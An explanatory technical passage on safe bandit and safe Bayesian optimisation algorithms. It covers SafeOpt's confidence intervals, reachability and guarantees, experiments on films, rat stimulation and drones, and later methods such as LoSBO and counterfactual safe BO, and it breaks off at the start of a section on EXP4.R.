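The minimum is meant to ensure fairness between suppliers. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe a film platform that has to give each content provider enough revenue to stay. Because the minimum applies to the total over all contexts, the platform can meet it in the contexts where doing so loses the least reward. If a provider's action films are nearly as good as its rivals' but its comedies are much worse, the platform can recommend the action films rather than the comedies. To plan this, the learner has to know how much worse an arm is in each context, not just that it is worse.

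The paper measures the shortfall of the learner's policy in each round, without letting a surplus in one round cancel a shortfall in another. Its optimistic algorithm assumes that each arm yields as much as the data allow. The regret of this algorithm grows only with a power of the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, but its total shortfall grows with √T. The pessimistic algorithm assumes that each arm yields as little as the data allow, and has a smaller total shortfall but larger regret.

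## How SafeOpt keeps every sampled reward above a threshold

Sui and colleagues require the learner to find the best arm without ever pulling one whose mean reward is below a threshold h. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a seed set of arms known to be safe and works outwards. It aims to identify one very good arm, as in a trial that ends by recommending a dose, rather than to maximise the total reward over all rounds.

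Take a drug with nine possible doses and these mean rewards:

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reward f | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of h = 0.2, dose 5 is the only unsafe dose, and dose 8 is the best. The learner knows only that dose 0 is safe.

### What the learner needs in advance

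Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless without assumptions about f. The learner therefore relies on both the seed set S₀, which here contains only dose 0, and the assumption that similar arms have similar rewards. This assumption takes two forms.

One is a limit on how fast the mean reward can change. If d(x, x′) is the distance between two arms, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

A function with this property is Lipschitz continuous, and L is its Lipschitz constant. In the example, the distance between two doses is the difference between their numbers, and L is 0.5. If dose 0 has a mean reward of 0.9, dose 1 must have a mean reward of at least 0.4, so it is safe. Dose 2's mean reward could be as low as −0.1, so the learner can't yet determine whether it is safe.

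The other form is a statistical model that turns noisy observations of a few arms into estimates for all of them. Sui and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the values at any finite set of arms are jointly normal. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, sets the covariance between the values at two arms. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2λ²)

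where the length scale λ determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. If λ is 2, neighbouring doses have a correlation of 0.88, and doses four apart have a correlation of 0.14.

After t observations, collected in the vector yₜ, the model's estimate for arm x and the variance of that estimate are

f̂ₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹yₜ

sₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹kₜ(x)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, Kₜ contains the covariances among the arms pulled so far, and kₜ(x) contains their covariances with x. Suppose the model starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every dose, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single pull of dose 0 yields 0.9. The estimate for dose 0 becomes 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.10. For dose 1 it becomes 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.48. For dose 4 it becomes 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.99,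 so the learner still knows almost nothing about dose 4.

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analyses GP-UCB under two alternative assumptions. Either f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, or f is a fixed function that only has to be smooth enough. In the second case, a norm ‖f‖ₖ measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. Sui and colleagues take the second approach. They assume that ‖f‖ₖ² is at most some number B, and use the Gaussian process only to calculate error margins. Their guarantee therefore holds for every function within the limit, with no assumption about how likely each one is. On a finite set of arms, many kernels give every function a finite norm, but the learner still needs numerical values for B and L before it has any data.

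### One round

At the start of round t, SafeOpt calculates an interval for each arm:

Qₜ(x) = f̂ₜ₋₁(x) ± √cₜ·sₜ₋₁(x)

The number cₜ sets how cautious the interval is. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with all earlier intervals for the same arm, so an arm's interval can narrow over time but never widen. The ends of the resulting interval are the arm's lower and upper confidence bounds, ℓₜ(x) and uₜ(x), and the difference between them is the width. For an arm in the seed set, the initial interval has lower bound h and no upper limit, because the learner already knows the arm is safe.

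Next, SafeOpt updates the certified safe set Sₜ. An arm x′ belongs to it if some arm x in the previous set Sₜ₋₁ satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

This is a worst-case calculation. Even if the reward at x is only its lower bound and falls at the maximum rate L between x and x′, the reward at x′ still meets the threshold. SafeOpt can certify dose 1 as safe without giving it to any patient, once the lower bound for dose 0 reaches 0.7, which is the threshold of 0.2 plus the largest possible drop of 0.5.

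SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of useful arm within the certified safe set:

- A *potential maximiser* is an arm that could still be the best one. Its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
- A *potential expander* is an arm that could still help certify a new one. It satisfies uₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one arm x′ outside the set.

The condition for an expander is the safety condition with the upper bound in place of the lower bound. SafeOpt can safely use this optimistic bound because the expander itself is already certified safe, so at worst a pull is wasted.

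Finally, SafeOpt pulls the maximiser or expander with the widest interval. Suppose it has certified doses 0 to 3 and has reached these intervals:

| Dose | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Potential maximiser | Potential expander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | no | no |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | no | yes |

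Dose 1 is the only potential maximiser, because no other dose can reach 1.10. Dose 3 is an expander because its upper bound of 0.90, minus 0.5, is above the threshold, so it might still certify dose 4. Dose 2 is twice as far from dose 4 and would need a mean of 1.2 to certify it, but dose 2's upper bound is lower than that. SafeOpt therefore pulls dose 3, even though the intervals already show that it is worse than dose 1. Dose 3 has a true mean of 0.6, so after enough pulls its upper bound will drop below 0.7. Dose 3 will then no longer be an expander, and SafeOpt will spend the remaining rounds on dose 1.

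A simpler method is to apply the usual UCB rule within the certified safe set. Sui and colleagues call this SAFE-UCB and use it for comparison in their experiments. In the round above, SAFE-UCB pulls dose 1, which has the highest upper bound, and it will never pull dose 3. That does no harm here. But if dose 3 had a mean of 0.8, pulling it could have certified dose 4, and SAFE-UCB would still not have pulled it. SafeOpt has a separate category for expanders because an unpromising arm at the edge of the safe set may be the only way to reach better ones.

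The learner can stop once every maximiser and expander has an interval no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. It then recommends the certified arm with the highest lower bound.

### How far a safe learner can get

SafeOpt will never find dose 8 from dose 0. To see how far it can get, suppose the learner could measure the mean reward of every arm in a set S to within ε. It could then certify

Rε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

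Sui and colleagues call Rε the one-step reachability operator. Measuring the newly certified arms may certify more, so they apply the operator again and again until the set stops growing. The result, R̄ε(S₀), is everything the learner can reach from the seed set. The highest mean reward in it is the ε-reachable maximum:

f*ε = max {f(x) : x in R̄ε(S₀)}

In the example, with ε = 0.1, an arm with mean reward f certifies every dose within a distance of (f − 0.3)/0.5:

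| Starting from | Mean reward | Distance it can certify | Newly certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Dose 1 |
| Dose 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Dose 2 |
| Dose 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Dose 3 |
| Dose 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

The reachable set is therefore {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the ε-reachable maximum is 1.2, at dose 1. The best dose yields 1.5.

Dose 4 is safe, with a mean reward of 0.3, but the learner never certifies it because it is too far from dose 3. More accurate measurements would not help, since even with ε = 0 the learner can use dose 3 to certify only doses within a distance of 0.8. If the clinic could also give doses in between, the learner could take smaller steps and get close to dose 4, where the mean reward falls to h + ε.

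Smaller steps would not get the learner to dose 8, because dose 5 is in the way. All the arms certified from a given arm are safe, so on a single scale of doses no step can jump over an unsafe one. A learner that started from dose 8 would certify doses 7 and 6, go no lower, and find the best dose. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, also warns that if the safe region consists of separate pieces, the learner may miss those in which it has no starting point.

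No algorithm with the same information could do better. A second drug could have the same mean rewards for doses 0 to 3 but a mean of 0.1 for every dose from 4 to 8. Its rewards would satisfy the same Lipschitz limit, and all of its higher doses would be unsafe. While the learner stays with doses 0 to 3, both drugs produce data with the same distribution, so the learner is equally likely to try a higher dose of either. If it is guaranteed to stay safe on the second drug with probability 95%, its chance of ever trying dose 8 of the first drug is at most 5%.

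Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the ε-reachable maximum instead of the global one. Later work has kept this kind of benchmark. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), for instance, also uses the best arm in the largest safe set reachable from the seed as its target, but defines reachability with the Gaussian process instead of a Lipschitz constant.

### What the theorem guarantees

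Theorem 1 of Sui and colleagues assumes that f has Lipschitz constant L and that ‖f‖ₖ² ≤ B. The seed set must not be empty, and every arm in it must be safe. The noise must average zero given everything that came before, and its size must have a fixed limit. The learner chooses an acceptable probability of failure δ and sets

cₜ = 2B + 300·γₜ·log³(t/δ)

where γₜ measures how much t pulls can reveal about f. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold:

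- f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t.
- f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*ε − ε in every round t ≥ t*, where x̂ₜ is the certified arm with the highest lower bound.

The failure probability δ covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.05, a run of any length has at most a 5% chance of containing an unsafe pull. The safety guarantee applies from the first round, but the second guarantee applies only from round t*. In the example, the second guarantee means that the recommended dose has a mean reward of at least 1.1, and dose 1 is the only reachable dose that meets this.

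The waiting time t* is the smallest positive whole number for which

t* / (cₜ*·γₜ*) ≥ C₁·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of arms reachable with perfect measurements and C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²). If cₜ and γₜ stayed the same, halving ε would take four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of reachable arms would take nearly twice as many. Because both grow with t, the true increase is somewhat larger.

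γₜ is the largest total amount of information about f that any choice of t pulls can provide. In the earlier model with λ = 2 and noise of 0.1, the first pull of dose 0 provides 2.31 units of information (in natural-logarithm units). A second pull of dose 0 adds only 0.34. Pulling dose 1 instead would add 1.59, and pulling dose 4 would add 2.30, almost as much as it would without the first pull. γₜ grows slowly because later pulls overlap more and more with earlier ones. On a finite set of arms it grows at most with the logarithm of t, so t* always exists. For large sets of arms and the kernel used here, Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than a power of log t, with an exponent that depends on the number of dimensions in which the arms vary.

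The theorem establishes that SafeOpt eventually finishes and stays safe while it runs, but the bound is useless for forecasting how long it takes. For the nine doses, with noise of 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, t* is more than a trillion patients. Much of that size comes from the formula for cₜ, which by round 100 extends each interval more than 600 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

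Sui and colleagues sketch the proof. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give a full proof for a version of SafeOpt with several safety limits and a much smaller interval multiplier. The only probabilistic step is the claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's interval contains its true mean in every round. The rest of the proof assumes that this holds.

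Safety then takes one line. If x′ is in the certified safe set, some certified arm x satisfies the safety condition, and so

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The first step uses the Lipschitz limit, the second holds because the interval is correct, and the third is the condition itself. SafeOpt pulls only certified arms, so it never pulls an unsafe one.

For the second guarantee, divide the run into stages, where a new stage begins whenever the certified safe set grows. Within a stage the intervals only narrow, so arms can stop being maximisers or expanders but cannot become either. SafeOpt always pulls the one with the widest interval, and the total information available is limited. After n rounds of a stage, the widest of these intervals is therefore no wider than

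√(C₁·cₜ·γₜ / n)

In time, every expander's confidence interval shrinks to a width of at most ε. Suppose the learner could still reach some uncertified arm x from a certified arm z, meaning f(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ h. The upper bound of z is at least f(z), so z is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(z) − ε, which is enough to certify x. So either the safe set grows and a new stage begins, or the learner has already certified everything in R̄ε(S₀).

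Every new stage adds at least one arm, and the certified set can never grow beyond R̄₀(S₀), so the number of stages is limited. The extra 1 in the bound allows for a final stage in which the set no longer grows. The best certified arm is always a potential maximiser, so its interval is also at most ε wide by the end of that stage. The arm with the highest lower bound is then at most ε worse than the best certified arm.

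Sui and colleagues describe a less conservative version that certifies any arm whose own lower bound is at least h, even if the Lipschitz limit does not certify it from a neighbouring arm. This version can use what the Gaussian process implies about the shape of f, so it may certify arms outside R̄₀(S₀). The theorem still holds, but with the total number of arms in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, which raises that factor from 5 to 9 in the example. Sui and colleagues say that this version sometimes performs better and is less sensitive to the choice of L. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants drop the Lipschitz condition and rely on the intervals alone.

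### The experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which may pull any arm, and with SAFE-UCB. They began with artificial problems built to satisfy the assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process over a square, using a 50 × 50 grid of points as the 2,500 arms. For each function, they picked 100 random starting points above the threshold and ran the algorithms from each for 100 rounds. They estimated L from the slopes of several other functions drawn from the same process.

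The experiments measured how far the best arm sampled so far fell short of the reachable maximum. On average, SafeOpt came closer to that maximum than SAFE-UCB, which sometimes failed to sample low-reward arms at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB beat the reachable maximum because it could cross unsafe regions to find better arms on the other side. But it sampled unsafe arms in the process, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB were very unlikely to sample below the threshold. These results are good evidence that SafeOpt works when its model is right, and they give some idea of how much reward a learner can lose by staying safe.

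The second experiment used MovieLens, a public dataset of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each film was an arm, and a film counted as unsafe if the user's rating was below the mean of all ratings. Sui and colleagues used the ratings of a training group of users to describe each film and each user in that group by 20 numbers. A user's predicted rating of a film is the sum of the products of the user's numbers and the film's matching numbers. They built a prior for new users from the spread of the training users' numbers. Under this prior, a new user's ratings form a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

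The algorithms ran for 300 rounds for each new user. They could recommend only films the user had rated, and they received the recorded rating as the reward. One user's seed set contained only *Return of the Jedi*, which that user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB explored more widely and had recommended an unsafe film, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, by its fourth recommendation.

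Across users, GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much earlier than the other two algorithms. When Sui and colleagues let the runs continue after unsafe recommendations, GP-UCB covered nearly all of the reachable set, but the films it chose had lower and more varied ratings on average. All three algorithms soon found a film with the top reachable rating, which is not hard when the scale has only five values.

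SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations here, but very rarely. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows a small probability of failure and assumes that the model is right. Twenty numbers cannot capture everything about a person's taste in films. When the model overrates a film for a particular user, repeated pulls would not average out the error, because the dataset holds one fixed rating. An occasional disappointing film is harmless, but the same error rate might not be acceptable with a drug.

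The third experiment was closer to the medical problem that motivated the paper. It used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Researchers had recorded how strongly the rats' leg muscles responded to 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord, using 126 electrode configurations. Each configuration was an arm, described by four numbers that gave the positions of its two electrodes. A stronger response was a higher reward, and a response below the threshold counted as unsafe because bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to these data, with a separate length scale for each of the four numbers.

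The results were similar to those for the films. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set and got stronger responses on average. SafeOpt's advantage over SAFE-UCB was small in both experiments with real data. It reached slightly more films, and its average muscle response was very close to SAFE-UCB's. The main evidence for treating expanders separately therefore comes from the artificial problems. On the real data, most of the gain in safety came from choosing only certified arms, which both algorithms do.

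Both experiments ran SafeOpt on existing data, film ratings in one and recorded responses to stimulation in the other, so it never chose a film for a user or a shock for an animal. Such tests can show how often the algorithm would have picked an arm with a poor recorded response, but not what happens if a patient's response changes during treatment or if the kernel has to come from other patients' data. In 2018, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, went further and reported clinical experiments with spinal cord stimulation, using a variant that expands the safe set first and then looks for the best arm.

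## What the SafeOpt guarantee assumes, and how later methods changed it

SafeOpt stays safe if every arm's interval contains the arm's true mean and no mean changes faster than the limit L. Both conditions depend on numbers the user has to supply before the first pull. The learner may pull unsafe arms if those numbers are too optimistic, and may never get beyond the seed set if they are too cautious.

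### What the user has to know in advance

The proof assumes that the seed set is safe. If dose 0 in the example were unsafe, SafeOpt could give it to the first patient and would never remove it from the certified safe set, because a seed arm's lower bound starts at h and can only rise. For robots, Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a safe but poor starting controller often comes from a simulation or from expert knowledge. The starting controller's performance must also exceed the threshold by some margin. In the drone trials, they could not set the threshold at the starting controller's own performance, because the learner could not then have certified any other setting.

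The user also needs a limit on the norm ‖f‖ₖ, which measures roughness. The model in the example starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but if the norm is 10, the mean at a given dose can be anywhere from −10 to 10. An interval that is right for all such functions must therefore extend 10 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. But nobody can observe the norm, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* finds no way to derive a limit on it from what users realistically know. Several of the expressions for the norm need exact values of f, and others help build intuition but do not give a number.

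The kernel has to suit the function too. In one of that paper's tests, the model's length scale was four times the true one, so the model overstated how similar neighbouring arms were. SafeOpt then made unsafe pulls in roughly one run in ten. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot both be right.) Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel before the experiment starts, because fitting it to data the learner chose can produce intervals that don't contain the true function.

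The Lipschitz constant L is easier to interpret because it bounds how much the mean reward can change from one dose to the next. Its true value in the example is 0.5. If the user set L to 0.2, accurate measurements of dose 1 would certify every dose up to dose 6, including the unsafe dose 5. If the user set it to 1, measurements of dose 0 could not certify even dose 1. Estimating L from data does not solve the problem, because the pulls that provide the data would already have to be safe.

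Later work has relaxed the requirement that the noise have a fixed maximum size. Newer interval formulas also allow noise with no maximum, such as normally distributed noise, as long as large errors are rare enough.

Finally, SafeOpt needs a finite set of arms, because it finds the expanders by checking each certified arm against the uncertified ones. For the drone's two controller parameters, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a grid of 100 values each, or 10,000 combinations. With six parameters, the same spacing would give a trillion. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes this kind of algorithm as impractical for more than three parameters.

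### Intervals too wide to use

In Sui and colleagues' theorem, the multiplier √cₜ is large mainly because cₜ contains the factor 300·ln³(t/δ). With t = 100 and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 132,000. Even if the information term γₜ is only 1, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

To certify dose 1, the learner has to bring the lower bound for dose 0 up to 0.7. Dose 0 has a mean of 0.9, so the margin must shrink to about 0.2. With noise of 0.1 and a multiplier of 360, the learner has to give dose 0 to more than 30,000 patients.

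The implementations listed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* use a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4 for their confidence intervals. The paper identifies no implementation with a theoretically valid multiplier, and infers from the descriptions of Sui and colleagues' experiments that they also used a rule of thumb.

With a multiplier of 2, every pull is still safe if the intervals are right, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe they are. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant multiplier roughly limits the probability of failure in each round instead of over the whole run. If the model is correct, an arm whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent pulls of such arms would have about a 50% chance of including an unsafe one. Most real pulls are further from the threshold, so the risk should usually be lower,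 but no theorem establishes by how much.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, it generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and calculated intervals with a multiplier of 2. On average, the function fell outside its interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets, but this percentage varied widely between functions.

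Such an error only matters for safety if it leads the learner to certify an unsafe arm. The paper therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, with 10,000 runs for each of 100 functions. Besides the fixed multiplier, it tried a modern formula with much smaller constants. If b is the assumed limit on the norm, R is the assumed size of the noise and Iₜ is the information gained so far, then

√cₜ = b + (R/σ)·√(2Iₜ + 2·ln(1/δ))

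With R = σ, δ = 0.05 and one unit of information, the second term is about 2.8, compared with more than 360 in the original theorem. Most of the width now comes from b. These are the results, with δ = 0.01 for the modern formula:

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
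| SafeOpt, b = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, b = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, b = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance is the recommended arm's height above the threshold, as a share of the height of the best arm.

With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs in a million, but nearly a third of its runs never started. With a limit of 2.5, the share of unsafe runs, averaged over all functions, was still below the permitted 1%. But the theorem's 1% bound applies to each function separately, and 13% of runs on the worst function were unsafe.

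The paper concludes that SafeOpt, in practice, is cautious but not strictly safe. That may be enough for a robot that can survive a few crashes, but Sui and colleagues wrote the algorithm for cases where a single bad choice can hurt a patient.

### Safety from the slope alone

The paper's remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses the Gaussian process only to choose among certified arms. To certify new ones, it relies on L and on a fixed limit E on the size of the noise. After a pull of arm x yields y, it certifies every arm x′ for which

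y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true mean of x is at least y − E, and the mean of x′ can be lower than that of x by at most L·d(x, x′). If L and E are correct, every certified arm is therefore certain to be safe, whatever the kernel or the norm. The user can also change the multiplier during the run to improve exploration without affecting safety.

Suppose the noise in the drug example never exceeds 0.1. Dose 0 then yields at least 0.8, and 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2, so a single patient is enough to certify dose 1. But LoSBO does not average repeated pulls, so if the user cautiously set E to 0.5, it could never certify dose 1 from dose 0, however many patients took dose 0. LoSBO therefore suits a machine with precise sensors better than a drug whose effects vary widely between patients. If a reading is ever wrong by more than E, LoSBO may certify an unsafe arm and will not remove it later.

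The experiments gave LoSBO a valid noise limit and a value of L 10% above the one calculated from the true function, so its perfect safety record is what the proof predicts. The results also show that it explores well, even though it has no guarantee of finding the best reachable arm. According to the paper, it would probably fail to explore on some unusual functions, although none turned up in the tests.

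A variant called LoS-GP-UCB doesn't use the grid. Each measurement certifies as safe a ball of arms around the measured arm, with radius (y − E − h)/L, and the algorithm looks for the highest upper confidence bound inside each ball. In tests with one parameter, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the modern formula. The paper also reports tests on problems with up to ten parameters.

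Unlike LoSBO, Berkenkamp and colleagues drop L because they find it hard to set, and certify any setting whose own lower bound meets the threshold. Their safety proof then depends entirely on the kernel and the norm. For strict safety, LoSBO's reliance on L seems better, because an engineer can at least argue about how fast a response can change but has no comparable way to argue about the norm.

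### Several limits, and a flying drone

Sui and colleagues' threshold applies to the reward, which can be a poor measure of danger for a robot. An aggressive controller may follow its path closely on average but overshoot, or exceed the limits on its control inputs. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore add separate safety functions g₁, …, g_q and require each to be at least zero in every trial. One such function might be a drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during the flight, minus the minimum allowed distance.

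The SafeOpt-MC algorithm (for "multiple constraints") keeps confidence intervals for the reward and for each safety function. It certifies a new setting as safe only if, for each safety function, some certified setting is close enough and has a high enough lower bound on that function. Different certified settings can meet this condition for different functions, such as one for obstacles and another for control inputs. The algorithm then tries the maximiser or expander with the widest interval for any of the functions.

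With probability at least 1 − δ, all the limits hold in every trial. This guarantee requires seed settings that satisfy every limit, a norm limit that covers all the functions together, and a measurement of each function from every trial. Without L, the safety guarantee still holds if the multiplier is large enough, but Berkenkamp and colleagues no longer prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach.

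The drone trials used no L and a fixed multiplier of 2, so they had neither guarantee. In the first series, reported by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the safety limit applied only to performance. The learner tuned two parameters, which controlled how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and its speed. The drone had to move one metre to the side, and the learner scored each setting over five seconds. The grid deliberately included settings that were certain to crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with one that makes the drone unstable.

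SafeOpt instead started with a stable but sluggish controller, tried a few similar settings, and then explored more of the safe region before refining the best setting. After 30 trials it had found a fast, smooth controller without trying an unsafe setting. This is encouraging but limited evidence for safety, because even if the trials had been independent, 30 without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per trial.

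A second series used a more sophisticated controller and allowed more complex constraints. The safe algorithm tried only safe settings until it could expand no further. Without the safety constraint, the search covered a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting. This comparison makes the second series better evidence, because the safe algorithm avoided a danger that the unconstrained search ran into.

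Berkenkamp and colleagues also let the best setting depend on a context, such as the drone's flying speed. The learner can then use data from one speed to help certify settings at another. They assume that for every context it meets, the learner either has a certified setting or stops and asks an expert.

### Spending the pulls differently

StageOpt, the 2018 variant, finishes expanding the safe set before it looks for the best arm. In the drug example, it would start with expanders such as dose 3. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, it still needs a Lipschitz constant. The run also has to be long enough for both stages. If it ends during the first, the learner may know which doses are safe but have little data on which is best.

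Both SafeOpt and StageOpt look for one good arm rather than a high total reward. Each pull of dose 3 yields 0.6 less than a pull of dose 1, which matters when every patient's outcome counts. In 2019, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis studied safe bandits with linear rewards, focusing on limiting regret, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They did the same for Gaussian processes in 2020.

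To prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, one must assume that the learner can reach the best safe arm, or compare it only with the best arm it can reach. A safe learner that starts from dose 0 can get at most 1.2 per round, while the best safe dose yields 1.5. Compared with that dose, it loses at least 0.3 per round, or 300 over 1,000 rounds.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* changes how the learner chooses where to expand. SafeOpt pulls the arm with the widest interval, but a wide interval does not mean that a pull will help certify anything. If responses to one dose are very noisy, for instance, another pull of it may reveal little even though its interval is wide. The paper's algorithm considers pairs of arms, one certified and one not. It looks for the pair in which a measurement of the certified arm x is expected to reveal most about whether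 the uncertified arm z is safe. In symbols, it maximises the mutual information

I({x, y}; 1[s(z) ≥ 0])

where y is the measurement, s is the safety function, and 1[s(z) ≥ 0] is 1 if z is safe and 0 if it is not. If x and z are so far apart that their values are nearly unrelated, the information is close to zero. The paper combines this rule with another that chooses measurements for what they reveal about the highest reward.

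The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid. The paper proves that it stays safe with high probability and can learn the value of the best reachable arm to any desired accuracy. It relies fully on the Gaussian process instead, so it needs the right kernel and bounds on the norm and the noise. Choosing measurements better does not reduce the risk from a wrong bound on the norm.

### Crossing an unsafe region

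All of these methods can miss the best arm if an unsafe region separates it from the seed set. GoSafe, a 2021 method for robots by Baumann, Marco and colleagues, avoids this problem. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, an algorithm of this kind can take the robot's dynamics into account during a trial and switch to a backup controller. The learner can then try an uncertified setting and stop before the robot reaches an unsafe state, so it no longer has to certify every setting between the seed set and the best arm.

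This requires a trial that takes time, sensors that detect trouble early, and a backup controller that can still rescue the robot then. A drug trial may have no equivalent, because a doctor cannot take back a dose the patient has swallowed.

### Comparing with a treatment the patient did not get

A new treatment may be acceptable only if the patient does about as well on it as on the standard one. Conservative bandits compare the learner's total reward with that of a baseline. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, instead compare outcomes for each patient. If Y(xₜ) is the outcome under the new treatment and Y(xₜˢ) the outcome the same patient would have had under standard care, then they want

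Y(xₜ) ≥ Y(xₜˢ) − ω

where ω is the shortfall they are willing to tolerate. The difficulty is that nobody ever observes Y(xₜˢ) for a patient who got the new treatment.

They estimate it from earlier patients, ideally ones who received standard care. They use half of these data to fit a prediction model (the user can choose a different split) and the other half to set a margin for error, based on how far the model's predictions fall short. The prediction plus this margin is an upper limit that the unobserved outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. Suppose the model predicts that standard care would lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and the margin is 6, so the upper limit is 16. If the new drug lowers it by 14 points and ω is 3, the constraint holds, because 14 is more than 16 − 3.

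With ε = 1% and equally weighted data, the method needs at least 99 patients in the second group. With fewer, the upper limit is infinite, and only standard care counts as safe.

The rest of the method comes from a 2024 paper by Zhang, Park and Simeone. The algorithm raises the multiplier after a violation and lowers it after a round without one, instead of calculating it from a norm. This enforces a long-term constraint, which keeps the share of rounds with a violation at or below a chosen rate α. The user no longer needs to know the norm, but the algorithm may have to harm some patients before it raises the multiplier. With α = 5%, up to 50 patients in 1,000 may do worse than the tolerance allows.

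Because the estimates of standard care can also be wrong, Avery and colleagues aim for a stricter rate:

α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε)

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is about 4%. A constraint with four such estimates would leave only about 1%.

The proof assumes that the earlier patients are comparable with the new ones, or that the user can correct for the differences by giving some patients more weight. For example, if a trial moves to a hospital with older patients, the older patients in the earlier data have to count for more. The theorem gives a probability of safety in each round, but it relies on a result from Zhang and colleagues that limits only the average over the run, which is a weaker guarantee.

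Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, where they could calculate the outcome of the standard procedure, and on film ratings, where the task was to recommend less popular films that users would like nearly as much as the most popular ones. The method kept violations below the permitted rate in both tests, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it. Most of the violations the method flagged were false alarms, which suggests that its margins were cautious.

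With wide margins or a small tolerance, it often falls back on standard care and learns little about new treatments. Avery and colleagues also warn that limiting the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine, because the rate is the same whether a shortfall is slight or disastrous.

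## How EXP4.R keeps average risk below a threshold

SafeOpt can certify an arm once and keep using it because the arm's mean reward never changes. Sun and colleagues drop this assumption. An arm that was harmless for a hundred rounds may be dangerous in the next, so no amount of data can certify it. Their algorithm, EXP4.R, therefore penalizes risk instead of keeping a list of safe arms. It raises the penalty when recent choices were too risky and lowers it when they were safe.

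### Risks chosen by an adversary

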